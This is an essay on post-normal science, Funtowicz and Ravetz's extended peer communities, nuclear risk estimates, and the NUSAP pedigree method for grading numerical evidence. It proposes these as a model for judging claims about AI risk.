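# Post-Normal Science and Extended Peer Communities as a Model for Judging AI Risk

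## Before 1990: peer review, nuclear risk and numbers that could not be tested

Post-normal science is an account of how science should serve public decisions when the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes are high and a decision is urgent (Funtowicz and Ravetz, *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, 1993). Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, philosophers of science who both started out in mathematics, developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s, mostly with nuclear power and pollution in mind. Their best-known proposal is that an "extended peer community" should check the evidence in such cases. This community consists of everyone with a stake in the issue who takes part in judging the quality of the evidence, with or without credentials in the subject. Environmental agencies and epidemiologists have since taken up the idea, and the dispute over the dangers of advanced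 artificial intelligence looks like another candidate.

The word "extended" assumes an ordinary peer community that somebody could extend.

### Peer review and who counts as a peer

When a researcher submits an article to a journal or applies for a grant, the editor or funder usually sends the submission to a few experts in the same field. These referees, who are usually anonymous, report on whether the methods are sound, whether the conclusions follow and whether the work adds anything. They seldom repeat the experiment, so peer review checks workmanship and plausibility but normally misses mistakes hidden in the raw data.

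The historian Melinda Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, shows that it is mostly a myth that peer review began with the first scientific journals of the seventeenth century, though many people trace it back to them, including Ravetz (2012) in *Sociology of science*. In 1831 the English polymath William Whewell proposed that two Fellows of the Royal Society should sign and publish a report on each paper sent to the Society's *Philosophical Transactions*. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock were the first to try, but they disagreed vehemently about their paper and struggled to draft a report both would sign. The reports soon became confidential advice. In the 1840s and 1850s a referee's job was to warn the editor of anything embarrassing, not necessarily to say whether the findings were true. *Nature* relied on its own staff's judgment well into the twentieth century.

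Refereeing became a mark of sound science only during the Cold War, in large part because of a dispute over how much say outsiders should have. US federal spending on research rose 25-fold between 1948 and 1953, and calls for Congress to have more say followed. In 1975 John Conlan, a Republican congressman, accused the National Science Foundation, a federal body that funds research, of ignoring its own referees. He wanted it to release every referee's report in full, with the referee's name, to applicants and the public. At hearings that July, almost every witness, scientist or official, defended review by colleagues as a crucial part of science. The foundation kept its powers largely intact and, according to Baldwin, people came to expect that scientists should assess scientific quality. Barely a decade later, Funtowicz and Ravetz began to argue for limits on that principle.

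Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, gave the best-known description of scientific peers. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called the everyday work of a mature field "normal science". It consists of solving puzzles within a paradigm, a model of good work that everyone in the field accepts, mostly without question. A chemist who sets out to measure the properties of a new compound does not first ask whether atoms exist. If enough puzzles remain unsolved, the community falls into crisis, and a new paradigm may replace the old one. In Kuhn's account, peers are people who have the right training and share the field's standards for a good problem and a good answer.

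Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *The Emergence of Post-Normal Science*, found an ambiguity in Kuhn's account of why physicists leave the foundations of physics alone. One reason is that puzzle-solving works, and another is that physicists ignore or dismiss colleagues who keep bringing the foundations up. The difference between these reasons hardly matters in a successful field, but it matters a great deal in a weak one, where a closed group can keep up a consensus that all is well when its results look nearly empty to outsiders. Kovacic and Funtowicz explain in *Post-Normal Science* that the name "post-normal" deliberately inverts Kuhn's term.

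### Questions that specialists could state but not settle

By the 1970s, regulators needed to know how likely a reactor was to melt down, or how many cancers a trace of a chemical would cause over thirty years. These have the form of scientific questions, and the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the word "trans-science" for questions of this sort. In an essay for the National Academies' *Uncertainty*, he wrote that the law requires an agency to control a hazard even though science often cannot supply the factual basis for the rule.

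Pollution's effects on health are usually small, slow and hard to separate from other causes of illness. A statistician can calculate how likely chance alone is to produce a cluster of cases. But J. C. Bailar, whom Funtowicz and Ravetz quote at length, thought that for the health risks of chemicals, other kinds of uncertainty far outweighed the random kind that statistics measures. Researchers may not know who was exposed, or to how much. The Black inquiry into an excess of childhood leukaemia around the Sellafield nuclear reprocessing plant in England used a verdict from Scottish law, "not proven", to describe the possible cause.

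Reactors pose a different difficulty because the accident in question has hardly ever happened. Engineers got round this with probabilistic risk assessment, which the aerospace industry had long used and which Norman Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study* made famous in 1975. As Weinberg describes it for the National Academies, the analyst tries to identify every sequence of subsystem failures that could end in the failure of the whole system. The analyst gives each step a probability, multiplies these to get the probability of each sequence, and adds up the sequences to get the probability of the accident. If a pump and its backup each fail to start once in a thousand attempts, both fail together once in a million attempts, provided the failures are independent. A single fire that could burn through the cables of both pumps would invalidate that figure.

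The analyst then multiplies each probability by the damage. With $p_i$ for the probability of accident $i$ and $c_i$ for its consequences, the risk is

$$R = \sum_i p_i c_i .$$

*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives a typical example from the 1980s, taken from a writer named Cohen. The worst meltdown normally considered would kill 50,000 people, but its probability is one in 100 million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Multiplying the two gives 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year. Cohen put this at about two per cent of the average harm from reactor accidents, so the catastrophe people feared most made up only a small part of the calculated harm.

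### Nearly zero times nearly infinity

In *Keeping Score*, the economist Talbot Page (1979) explained the problem with basing policy on the product of a risk's probability and its cost. A "zero-infinity dilemma" is a risk that combines a nearly zero probability with a nearly infinite cost. Rasmussen's summary put the chance of a catastrophic meltdown at one in five billion per reactor-year. The world then had some hundreds of reactor-years of experience without a meltdown, but Page pointed out that this record was also compatible with a chance of one in a thousand.

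A little arithmetic bears this out. Take 500 reactor-years as a round figure for the record, and Cohen's 50,000 deaths as the damage:

| Chance of catastrophe per reactor-year | Chance of 500 reactor-years without one | Expected deaths per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 billion | 99.99999% | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 50 |

A clean record is unsurprising under every row's estimate, so it does little to show which is right, even though expected deaths differ by a factor of five million between the top and bottom rows. Around 3,000 reactor-years without a catastrophe would make the one-in-a-thousand figure hard to believe, because a record that clean would have only about a five per cent chance of occurring if the figure were right. Similar support for the one-in-five-billion figure would take some 15 billion reactor-years. Page added that society needs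 the estimate before it builds the reactors.

The middle row shows what happens when the analyst's own fallibility enters the sum. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that the study overlooked some important route to disaster, and that in this case the true probability is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then

$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{5\ \text{billion}} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1000} \approx \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

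Nearly all of the answer comes from the second term, which the study did not calculate. Years of careful work on pumps and valves went into the first term, which has almost no influence on the result. Nobody can measure that one per cent either; it might be a tenth of a per cent or ten. The calculated risk becomes meaningless in the sense that it depends mostly on somebody's guess about what the analysis left out. *The Emergence of Post-Normal Science* makes the same point without the algebra: real disasters tend to result from sequences that nobody thought to put in the model.

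In March 1979, the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. Ravetz (2006) argues in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability* that only this accident broke the complacency of the risk analysts, who then had to admit a class of zero-infinity risks whose product is "indeterminate". Ravetz writes that the reactor "exploded", but it did not, and a partial meltdown that the building largely contained was not the catastrophe to which Rasmussen had given one chance in five billion. Specialists had also noticed the problem before the accident. Page, writing when it was still possible to describe a record with no meltdown, says the term "zero-infinity" was already in frequent use. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis told the US nuclear regulator that the Rasmussen study greatly understated its margins of error,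 and the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary two months before the accident. Expert review therefore did catch this number, but it did so three years after publication and at a regulator's request, not through a journal.

Other critics objected to multiplying probability by consequence at all. Probe International's *Probability Times Consequence* (1986), a polemic from a campaign group, complains that science classes taught students to treat the two as interchangeable, and calls that religion or politics. The tone is overheated, but the objection has merit. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths give the same product, and no data about reactors can show that a society ought to regard them as equal.

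Defenders of such numbers argued that somebody has to make decisions and needs something to base them on. *The Emergence of Post-Normal Science* recounts such an exchange about computer models of global problems. The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane called studies that feed one unverified model into another "speculations without empirical check". Nathan Keyfitz answered that such models "are still the best guide to policy that we have". Funtowicz and Ravetz granted that traditional science had nothing better to offer, but they complained that almost nobody was checking the quality of what it did offer, including the input figures. In many studies of industrial risk, those figures might be no more than guesses collected from experts.

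### Science as craft work

Ravetz had been thinking about quality for some time. He was born in Philadelphia in 1929, came to Cambridge on a Fulbright scholarship in 1950 and took a doctorate in pure mathematics. He lost his American passport in 1955, during the McCarthy years, and got it back in 1958. By then he had moved to the University of Leeds to help set up a centre for the history and philosophy of science. He published *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* in 1971.

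Its argument, as Ravetz (2016) later put it in *Democratizing Science in an Age of Uncertainty*, is that research is "craftsmen's work" and not a simple discovery of facts. A young scientist learns from a supervisor which instrument to distrust, or when a result is too clean, and little of this reaches a textbook. The research community passes on these standards, and rules cannot enforce them from outside because researchers are clever enough to satisfy a rule without doing the work properly. Objective knowledge therefore depends on scientists' subjective commitment to quality and above all, as Ravetz wrote in 2006, on the ethics of the community's leaders. The thesis is difficult to test because no one can measure a field's morale, but it implies that problems should appear in new fields that have no craft tradition and work for clients who want a particular answer. Reactor risk assessment,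 which in Ravetz's account served mainly the civil nuclear industry, fitted that description rather well.

In the 1970s Ravetz drafted a report on the acceptability of risks for the Council for Science and Society in London, and sat on the British group that oversaw genetic engineering. Funtowicz, who had taught mathematics, logic and research methods in Buenos Aires, left Argentina during the military dictatorship and became a research fellow at Leeds in the 1980s. Their 1985 paper distinguished three types of risk assessment. It already contained the idea of post-normal science under the name "total environmental assessment", according to Kovacic and Biggeri (2023) in *Post-normal science 30 years on*. Their 1990 book presented NUSAP, a notation for reporting a number together with its quality.

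Their argument had a political purpose from the beginning, as Ravetz openly acknowledges. They set out to show that some problems that look scientific cannot, even in principle, be settled by puzzle-solving, and to use that conclusion to justify letting more people into the debate. But even if experts cannot settle a question, it does not follow that anyone else can help. Ravetz took years to see how laypeople might contribute. He blamed his training in pure mathematics, where some fields have fewer than a dozen people who can judge one another's work and an untrained reader has nothing to add. He came to think that policy disputes seldom depend on theory that deep.

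### AI risk claims in December 2026

An AI risk claim is a statement that an AI system has done, could do or will not do some kind of harm, or a statement of how likely, large or soon the harm is. A claim that gives a probability, date or size is an AI risk estimate. The figure may come from a measurement, such as the share of trials in which an AI model helped with a dangerous request; from a forecasting model, such as one that projects past progress to the year when AI could do most research unaided; or from asking people, such as surveying researchers on the odds of human extinction. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, publish assessments of their own products. Government institutes test some of the same models. Academics run experiments and surveys, forecasting groups publish dates and odds, and independent writers argue about all of it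 on blogs and forums.

Journal referees see few claims about AI risk. Companies publish their own assessments, often on the day they release the model, and forecasters decide for themselves when to post a forecast. Journal review commonly takes months, by which time the company may have replaced the model. To check a company's figure, a referee would also need the model, the test questions and the records, much of which the company keeps to itself. For the largest claims, it is unclear whom an editor should ask. Computer scientists know the machines, but the probability that AI will end civilisation also depends on how governments, markets and armies would behave, and there is no past case from which anyone could have learned to estimate it.

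## 1990 to 2010: a notation for grading the quality of numbers

Rasmussen's figure of one in five billion looks as reliable on the page as the boiling point of water. The people who produce a figure usually know how far to trust it, but readers seldom receive that knowledge along with the number. *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992) describes how scientific advisers lose lay readers if they spell out every caveat in prose, but convey a certainty the facts do not support if they leave the caveats out.

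Funtowicz and Ravetz meant NUSAP as the remedy. In their 1990 book, *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, they tried the notation on radiological hazards, energy technologies and the value of ecosystems.

### The five boxes

The letters stand for Numeral, Unit, Spread, Assessment and Pedigree. Costanza and his co-authors took their example from the World Resources Institute, an American research group, which had forecast in the 1980s that the Earth would warm by between 1.6 and 4.5 °C over the next forty years. In full NUSAP form the forecast becomes

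$$3 \quad ^\circ\mathrm{C} \quad \pm 50\% \quad [0.5] \quad \{2,2,2\}$$

The numeral is 3. The original range seemed precise to a tenth of a degree at each end, and rounding removes that indefensible digit. A numeral can also be deliberately vague. PBL's *Goals and use*, part of the Dutch environmental assessment agency's guidance on uncertainty, gives the example of "a million", which seldom means exactly 1,000,000. The unit is degrees Celsius. For money, the unit box might also include a date, as in 1983 dollars per acre. The spread is ±50%, the familiar error bar.

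The assessment is a judgment of how reliable the number is. It can be a word such as "optimistic" or a grade between 0 and 1, here 0.5. The grade comes from the pedigree, {2,2,2}, which records how people produced the number.

Funtowicz and Ravetz matched the last three boxes to three levels of uncertainty. Spread conveys inexactness, which standard statistical routines can handle. Assessment conveys unreliability, which takes a practitioner's judgment. Pedigree conveys what they call the "border with ignorance", the limit of a field's theories and data. Costanza and colleagues explain the difference between spread and grade with a marksman whose rifle has a faulty sight. The shots cluster tightly but miss the bullseye, so the spread is small and the grade should be low. Anyone can check the target on a firing range, but nobody can yet check a forecast for forty years ahead against the outcome,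 so people can only inspect the method that produced it.

A second scale is useful in practice because a wide interval may mean either that the quantity itself varies a lot or that nobody has studied it properly, and more research will narrow the interval only in the second case. A statistician might do without the scale and simply widen a ±50% interval they distrust. Costanza and colleagues object that, within probability theory, doubt about a probability distribution must be expressed as another probability distribution, which is hard to interpret.

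The forecast period in the warming example is almost over. The Earth has warmed by a little under one degree since the late 1980s, so the total rise will almost certainly be below the range as Costanza and colleagues worded it. The error bar alone would have misled a reader. The grade of 0.5 at least indicated that the range might be wrong, though not in which direction.

### Scoring a pedigree

A pedigree matrix is a table of ranked descriptions. The scorer finds the description in each column that best fits the number and writes down that description's rank, from 0 to 4. Costanza and colleagues used three columns, for theory, data and degree of acceptance. They gave the warming forecast a 2 for theory because it came from a computational model, a 2 for data because the inputs were calculated, and a 2 for acceptance because opinion was divided.

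The acceptance column is the weakest part of this early version. It gives full marks to a figure that everyone in the field believes, "all but cranks", and a closed group with nearly empty results could earn that score by agreeing with itself. Dutch researchers who later applied the method to emissions and energy left the column out and scored how well others had checked the number. Their criteria, in slightly shortened wording, were these:

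| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Theoretical understanding | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the quantity | Controlled experiments or many direct measurements | Well-established theory | Best practice in an established discipline | Compared with independent measurements of the same quantity |
| 3 | Good fit | Field data or few direct measurements | Accepted but partial theory | Reliable and commonly accepted | Compared with independent measurements of a closely related quantity |
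| 2 | Well correlated, but a different thing | Modelled or indirect data | Partial theory, limited consensus | Acceptable, limited consensus | Compared with measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary theory | Preliminary, unknown reliability | Weak and indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

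"Proxy" refers to how close the thing measured is to the thing wanted. Tree rings, for instance, are a proxy for the temperature of a past century. To get the grade, which later users call strength, the analyst adds the scores and divides by the highest possible total. With $m$ criteria and scores $s_1$ to $s_m$,

$$\text{strength} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_m}{4m}.$$

For the warming forecast this is 6/12, or 0.5.

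Costanza and colleagues also gave rules for carrying grades through a calculation. A product takes the lowest grade among its factors. A sum takes the average of its terms' grades, weighted by the size of each term. In the earlier reactor sum, a guess about overlooked accidents supplied nearly all of the total. If the study's own term earned a grade of 0.7 and the guess 0.1, the total would get 0.1. An error bar calculated from the study's data alone would not have shown the low quality of the total.

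Another rule raises the grade by up to half when two independent procedures produce nearly the same figure. This is reasonable if the procedures really are independent, but that is hard to establish when modellers borrow one another's inputs. Costanza and colleagues conceded that the details of some rules were arbitrary and could be changed. They also noticed that grades nearly always fall during a calculation, sometimes drastically, and suggested that many accepted computations would prove to be of very low quality.

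### The statistician who went to the newspaper

NUSAP might have remained an academic proposal without a scandal in the Netherlands. On 20 January 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician at RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, published an article in the newspaper *Trouw*, which also ran a front-page interview with him under the headline "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives". Petersen (2006) recounts the affair in *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science*. De Kwaadsteniet had tried for years to convince his superiors that the institute relied too heavily on computer simulation. He charged that its yearly *State of the Environment* report suggested more accuracy than it had, because many figures came from models that nobody had rigorously compared with observations.

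RIVM suspended De Kwaadsteniet. Its environment director, Klaas van Egmond, replied that models were "condensed knowledge", without which no one could connect pollution to its sources. He was right that models are needed for this, since an ozone reading does not identify the factory or road responsible, but he did not address whether a reader of the report could tell a modelled figure from a measured one. The matter reached parliament within days. The environment minister, Jan Pronk, defended the institute's integrity and gave it more money for monitoring, in return for regular outside reviews and clearer statements of uncertainty, which addressed much of De Kwaadsteniet's criticism.

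Outside experts reviewed RIVM's main models that same year. Its assessment branch, now a separate agency called PBL, then wrote guidance with Utrecht University and foreign specialists and released it in December 2002. The guidance covers six parts of an assessment: framing the problem, involving stakeholders, choosing indicators, appraising the available knowledge, mapping the uncertainties and reporting them. NUSAP is one of the tools it recommends. Petersen reports that the agency's modellers became more reflective about their choices and that reports paid more attention to uncertainty. This is an insider's impression, since he worked there, helped write the guidance and gives no figures.

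### Paint, energy and power lines

The clearest demonstration of the method concerns paint. Solvents evaporate as paint dries and contribute to smog, so the Dutch government tracks these emissions each year. Nobody can measure them directly, so analysts calculated them from national paint sales in five sectors, import volumes, an assumed solvent content for the imported paint, and experts' guesses at how much thinner people add.

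Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues interviewed experts about each input, as they describe in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*. Each interview began with the pitfalls of expert judgment, such as overconfidence, and then covered the strengths and weaknesses of each input. The expert then scored the input's pedigree and gave a probability distribution for its true value. A computer repeatedly drew random values from those distributions and added up the emissions each time. For 1998 the total was 52,000 tonnes, and 95 per cent of the results fell within 15 per cent of that figure.

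By the standards of environmental statistics that looks respectable. The pedigree scores, of which these are a selection, give a less comfortable picture:

| Input | Proxy | Empirical | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National sales, do-it-yourself paint | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Volume of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Thinner added in industry | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
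| Solvent content of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

The scores for the solvent content add up to 4.5 out of a possible 16, or about 0.3. A weak input does no harm if it barely affects the answer, so van der Sluijs and colleagues plotted strength against influence in a "diagnostic diagram". The vertical axis shows each input's share of the variance in the result, and the horizontal axis shows its strength, from strong on the left to weak on the right. The inputs to worry about are at the top right. Shaddick and Zidek report in *Spatio–Temporal Methods in Environmental Epidemiology* that the solvent content of imported paint accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. Most of the uncertainty in a national statistic therefore came from one assumption that nobody had checked. Testing some tins of imported paint would have improved the total more than any refinement of the sales figures.

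TIMER, a model of the world energy system that supplied emission scenarios for the UN climate panel, was harder to grade because it has about 300 variables. Van der Sluijs and colleagues first varied each one between half and one and a half times its normal value to find which most affected projected carbon dioxide emissions. Then 19 specialists in energy and uncertainty assessment scored 39 parameters, sorted into 18 groups. Three inputs fell near the danger zone: the population scenario, the rate at which energy efficiency improves on its own, and the shift of economies from one kind of activity to another.

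The TIMER study also exposed a limit of the diagram. An input's influence is measured within the model, so it may come out too low if poor theory led the modellers to represent the input badly. Van der Sluijs and colleagues suspected this of the variable for the depletion of nuclear fuel, which had very weak support and only a moderate effect.

The weak point of a calculation is sometimes an assumption that never appears as a parameter. Epidemiologists had found an association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines, and a Dutch ministry asked RIVM how many cases there would be if the lines were the cause. RIVM estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, against a national total of about 110. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes how researchers later examined the calculation and found 35 assumptions, not all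 of them stated in the original report. Workshop participants, including RIVM's own experts, ranked the assumptions by influence and scored their pedigree, and the most influential had the lowest scores. The most influential of all was the assumption that the lines cause leukaemia, which is easy to overlook when the result is given as a number of cases.

Saltelli and colleagues built this kind of search into a procedure they call sensitivity auditing. Ordinary sensitivity analysis tests how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs. The seven rules of sensitivity auditing add questions about the modelling as a whole, including whether someone is using the model mainly to impress, what the modellers leave unstated, and whether they are answering the right question. Saltelli and colleagues also want stakeholders to take part in the audit.

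### From scores to error bars

Pedigree scores have found a regular use in life-cycle assessment, the practice of adding up a product's environmental effects from raw material to waste. A single assessment can draw on thousands of figures, often with no information about their error. PRé Sustainability's *Improved pedigree matrix approach for ecoinvent* describes the shortcut that ecoinvent, a database of such figures, adopted. The analyst scores each figure from 1 to 5 on reliability, completeness, and how well it matches the time, place and technology in question. Here 1 is the best score. Each score has an uncertainty factor $U_i$, and a basic factor $U_b$ depends on the kind of quantity. They combine as

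$$\sigma_g^2 = \exp\sqrt{(\ln U_b)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{5} (\ln U_i)^2},$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the geometric standard deviation. This is the counterpart of the ordinary standard deviation for quantities that vary by multiplication, and about 95 per cent of values should lie between the stated figure divided by $\sigma_g^2$ and the figure multiplied by it. In ecoinvent's original scheme, middling scores of 3 throughout give factors of 1.10, 1.05, 1.10, 1.02 and 1.20. With a basic factor of 1.05 the result is 1.27, so a recorded use of 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity would probably lie between 79 and 127.

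The formula is convenient, but it removes the separation on which NUSAP rests. It turns doubts about how a number was produced into an error bar around that number, which treats poor evidence as a source of imprecision but never of bias. The error bar also stays surprisingly narrow. With the worst score on all five indicators and the same basic factor, $\sigma_g^2$ is only about 2.5. For a figure based on incomplete data of dubious reliability, from the wrong decade, region and technology, the formula would still give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 40 to 252 kilowatt-hours.

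The original factors came from expert judgment. Researchers later compared them with data, and PRé Sustainability welcomed the results as evidence that the matrix "can be a reasonable basis" for estimating uncertainty. The company develops SimaPro, a widely used life-cycle assessment program that includes the matrix, so its endorsement carries somewhat less weight. According to SimaPro's *How can I determine the uncertainty value of my data set?*, a help page still current in 2026, the user right-clicks on the uncertainty field and fills in the scores, while the basic factor comes from expert panels. Few of Funtowicz and Ravetz's ideas have reached so many working analysts, but this version leaves out much of the reasoning behind them.

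### Objections to the grades

The most technical objection is that the scores are ranks, and averaging them treats the steps between ranks as equal. Suppose one figure scores 4, 1 and 0 and another scores 2, 2 and 2. The second has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.42. But the matrix doesn't establish that moving from a guess to an indirect measurement is as large an improvement as moving from field data to a controlled experiment. If the five ranks counted as 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, which keeps their order, the first figure would score higher, 9 to 6. A close ranking between two numbers can therefore depend on the spacing between ranks, which nobody measured. The paint result is safer, because the solvent content scored low on every criterion and would come out weak under almost any spacing.

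An average also doesn't show which criteria a number is weak on. A number with excellent data and no validation can get the same grade as one that is mediocre on every criterion, although the first needs an independent check and the second has to be redone from scratch. Printing the individual scores solves this. The energy study did so with "kite diagrams", polygons with one axis for each criterion. Green extends from the centre to the lowest score any expert gave, amber continues from there to the highest, and the rest is red.

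The amber band can be wide. In some groups one expert's low score shrank the green area so much that the researchers drew a second, paler kite without it. They had chosen not to ask for a consensus because they regarded disagreement as information about the state of knowledge. PBL's *Guidance on application* likewise advises analysts to record the reason for every score and to find out whether a split panel reflects competing schools of thought. Experts may also differ because they read "acceptable method" differently, and the kite looks the same in either case. A narrow band doesn't prove that the scale is reliable either, since the energy experts discussed each parameter together before they scored it. A proper test would have separate panels grade the same number without conferring. PBL's *Strengths and limitations*, which was still on the agency's website in 2026, concedes that the scoring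 is partly subjective, that the choice of experts can bias it, and that no system exists for checking the quality of NUSAP assessments themselves.

Another objection is that a grade of 0.3 is itself falsely precise. Costanza and colleagues anticipated this, calling the scale "a simple and suggestive index, and not a measured quantity" and warning against building complex mathematics on it. The warning was sound, but a few pages later they added and multiplied grades, and ecoinvent's formula goes further. One digit is enough to show that the solvent figure is much less reliable than the sales figures, and few decisions need more than that.

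David Wojick, an analyst of policy debates, raised a more political difficulty in an online exchange about a short guide by Funtowicz. He argued that both sides will fight over the grades, because people who favour a policy say the evidence is certain enough and people who oppose it say it is not. No doubt they will, but somebody can settle an argument over whether anyone has tested the solvent in imported paint, which is seldom true of an argument over whether "the science" is sound.

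So it matters who does the scoring. Van der Sluijs and colleagues hoped that NUSAP would open numbers to criticism from lay people as well as experts, but the panels in their case studies consisted of experts. For one set of Dutch environmental forecasts, experts even answered the scoring-card question about whether stakeholders would have made the same assumption as the modellers.

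## 1991 to 1993: the diagram of uncertainty and stakes, and quality as the standard

Grading a number as the Dutch researchers did takes a lot of expert time and is unnecessary for most numbers. Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted a way to recognise the questions that ordinary review cannot handle, and a principle for deciding who else should take part. Kovacic recalls that in 1991 they called the result "second-order science". Their 1993 article, *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, gave it its lasting name, post-normal science, and the diagram people now associate with it.

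### Two axes and three zones

The diagram is a quarter-circle with its corner at the bottom left. The horizontal axis shows systems uncertainties, a term used because the problem is to understand or manage a complex reality rather than find one particular fact. The vertical axis shows decision stakes, meaning the costs, benefits and value commitments of everyone involved. Each axis has three levels, and arcs around the corner mark off three zones.

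The diagram's three levels of uncertainty are technical, methodological and epistemological, which NUSAP expresses as spread, assessment and pedigree respectively. The chance that the reactor study overlooked a possible accident is epistemological, because it lies at the core of the problem and nobody can remove it.

Stakes are low when a result has a simple outside use that need not concern the researcher. They rise when a professional works for a client, whose aims are never perfectly defined, and are highest when the purposes of different stakeholders conflict.

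| Zone | Uncertainty | Stakes | What drives the work | Who judges it, besides specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Technical | Simple purposes | A mission | Users and managers |
| Professional consultancy | Methodological | A client's purposes | Service to the client | Clients |
| Post-normal science | Epistemological or ethical | Conflicting purposes | A public issue | Everyone with a stake |

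Pure research, which Funtowicz and Ravetz call core science, sits right at the corner of the diagram. Curiosity drives it, no outside interests depend on it, and researchers seldom start a project unless they expect to solve its puzzle.

The middle zone explains a lot of public confusion. A patient can ask for a second opinion without insulting the doctor, and nobody expects two architects to produce the same design. Funtowicz and Ravetz argue that two safety engineers analysing a complex plant will likewise produce different models, and perhaps different conclusions. People who mistake the question for applied science will think one of the engineers must be incompetent.

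The article gives no units for either axis and no procedure for placing an issue. According to the article, it is enough that one can in principle identify the dominant elements. Two people can therefore place the same issue differently, and misplacing it has consequences. Hiis Hauge, whose paper appears in NUSAP's *Special Issue on Post Normal Science, Futures, March 2011*, studied the scientific advice behind fish quotas in the north-east Atlantic. The advisory body treated its uncertainty as technical, although the gaps in knowledge went much deeper, and reported fish stocks with "hyper-precision". Its choice of model also changed who would bear the risk of a mistake, which the precise figures did not show.

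### How an issue moves between zones

Applied science appears in all three zones of the full diagram because each outer zone contains the ones inside it. A chemist who measures a poison in river water follows the same routine whether or not there is a lawsuit over the river. The lawsuit changes who sets the problem and who judges the answer. A yearly average may serve a regulator's general purposes but hide brief peaks or harm to unusually sensitive people. Someone who lives beside the river might ask for the peaks, which the chemist would then measure with equally routine methods.

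Funtowicz and Ravetz present post-normal science as a complement to the older kinds of science and do not dispute the technical skill of qualified scientists in their usual work. Curry (2012), in *Special issue on postnormal climate science*, quotes a later formulation in which fact-finding is "still regarded as necessary but no longer sufficient".

Secrecy can push an issue outward on the diagram even if the science is simple. Applied research often belongs to the company or agency that paid for it. If the results matter to public policy and the owner withholds them, the dispute becomes one about power and the right to know, even though the measurements are as certain as before. Journalists, lawyers and pressure groups then join in.

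Issues can also move inward on the diagram. According to Funtowicz and Ravetz, open debate clarifies positions and prompts new research, which then makes the professionals' work more effective. Their example is lead in petrol, where people eventually agreed that the health hazard was unacceptable although the evidence was not conclusive. They give it one sentence and do not describe who took part, so it is weak support for wider review. Conventional applied science also strengthened the case for removing the remaining lead from petrol. Blood tests in a national survey showed that the average American's blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, while sales of leaded petrol were falling.

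Funtowicz and Ravetz call dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning waste and of some chemical processes, a "yo-yo risk" because experts' opinion of its danger kept going up and down. They advised governments to base policy on the uncertainty itself and to stop expecting the next study to settle the question. Events after 1993 support their advice fairly well. The US Environmental Protection Agency began reassessing dioxin in 1991 and did not publish its conclusions on effects other than cancer until 2012.

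### Either attribute, or all four conditions

The article contains two different tests for when post-normal science applies. According to the abstract, it is appropriate "when either attribute is high", meaning uncertainty or stakes. The famous formula joins uncertain facts, disputed values, high stakes and urgent decisions with "and", which suggests that all four conditions must hold.

The difference is large. If each of the four conditions is simply present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations. Only one has all four. Twelve have uncertain facts or high stakes or both. A few cases show what each test lets in:

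| Case | Facts uncertain | Values in dispute | Stakes high | Decision urgent | Either attribute high | All four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing coasts for sea-level rise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In | In |
| Galileo's astronomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In | Out |
| A firm withholds simple data on a pollutant | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | In | Out |
| A large bridge of standard design | No | No | Yes | No | In | Out |

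Funtowicz and Ravetz themselves use the first three cases. They describe Galileo's work as extreme in both uncertainty and stakes, because it ranged from astronomical technique to religious orthodoxy, and they see a continuity between such work and post-normal science. Their examples therefore need the broader test.

If stakes depended only on how many people could die, the routine structural calculations for a bridge would call for a public inquiry, which nobody wants. The article avoids this absurd result only because the top level of the stakes axis requires a conflict of purposes, and everyone wants the bridge to stand. "High" is therefore a misleading word for that end of the axis. Values also appear on both axes, as commitments on the vertical one and as "ethical" uncertainty at the far end of the horizontal one, so the axes are not independent.

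Even with that correction, the broad test includes too much. Suppose a dam would certainly wipe out a species of fish, and people disagree only about whether the electricity is worth the loss. The issue belongs in the outer zone because the purposes conflict, but an extended peer community would have no uncertain evidence to check. Funtowicz and Ravetz insist that post-normal science is a type of science and "not merely politics or public participation", but the dam dispute seems to involve only politics and public participation.

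The strict test excludes cases the framework was made for. Kovacic and Funtowicz treat radioactive waste at Sellafield as a landmark case, yet that controversy has lasted for decades, so it is hard to call urgent. Urgency is also hard to reconcile with the remedy, because a dialogue among everyone with a stake takes time, and an urgent decision leaves little.

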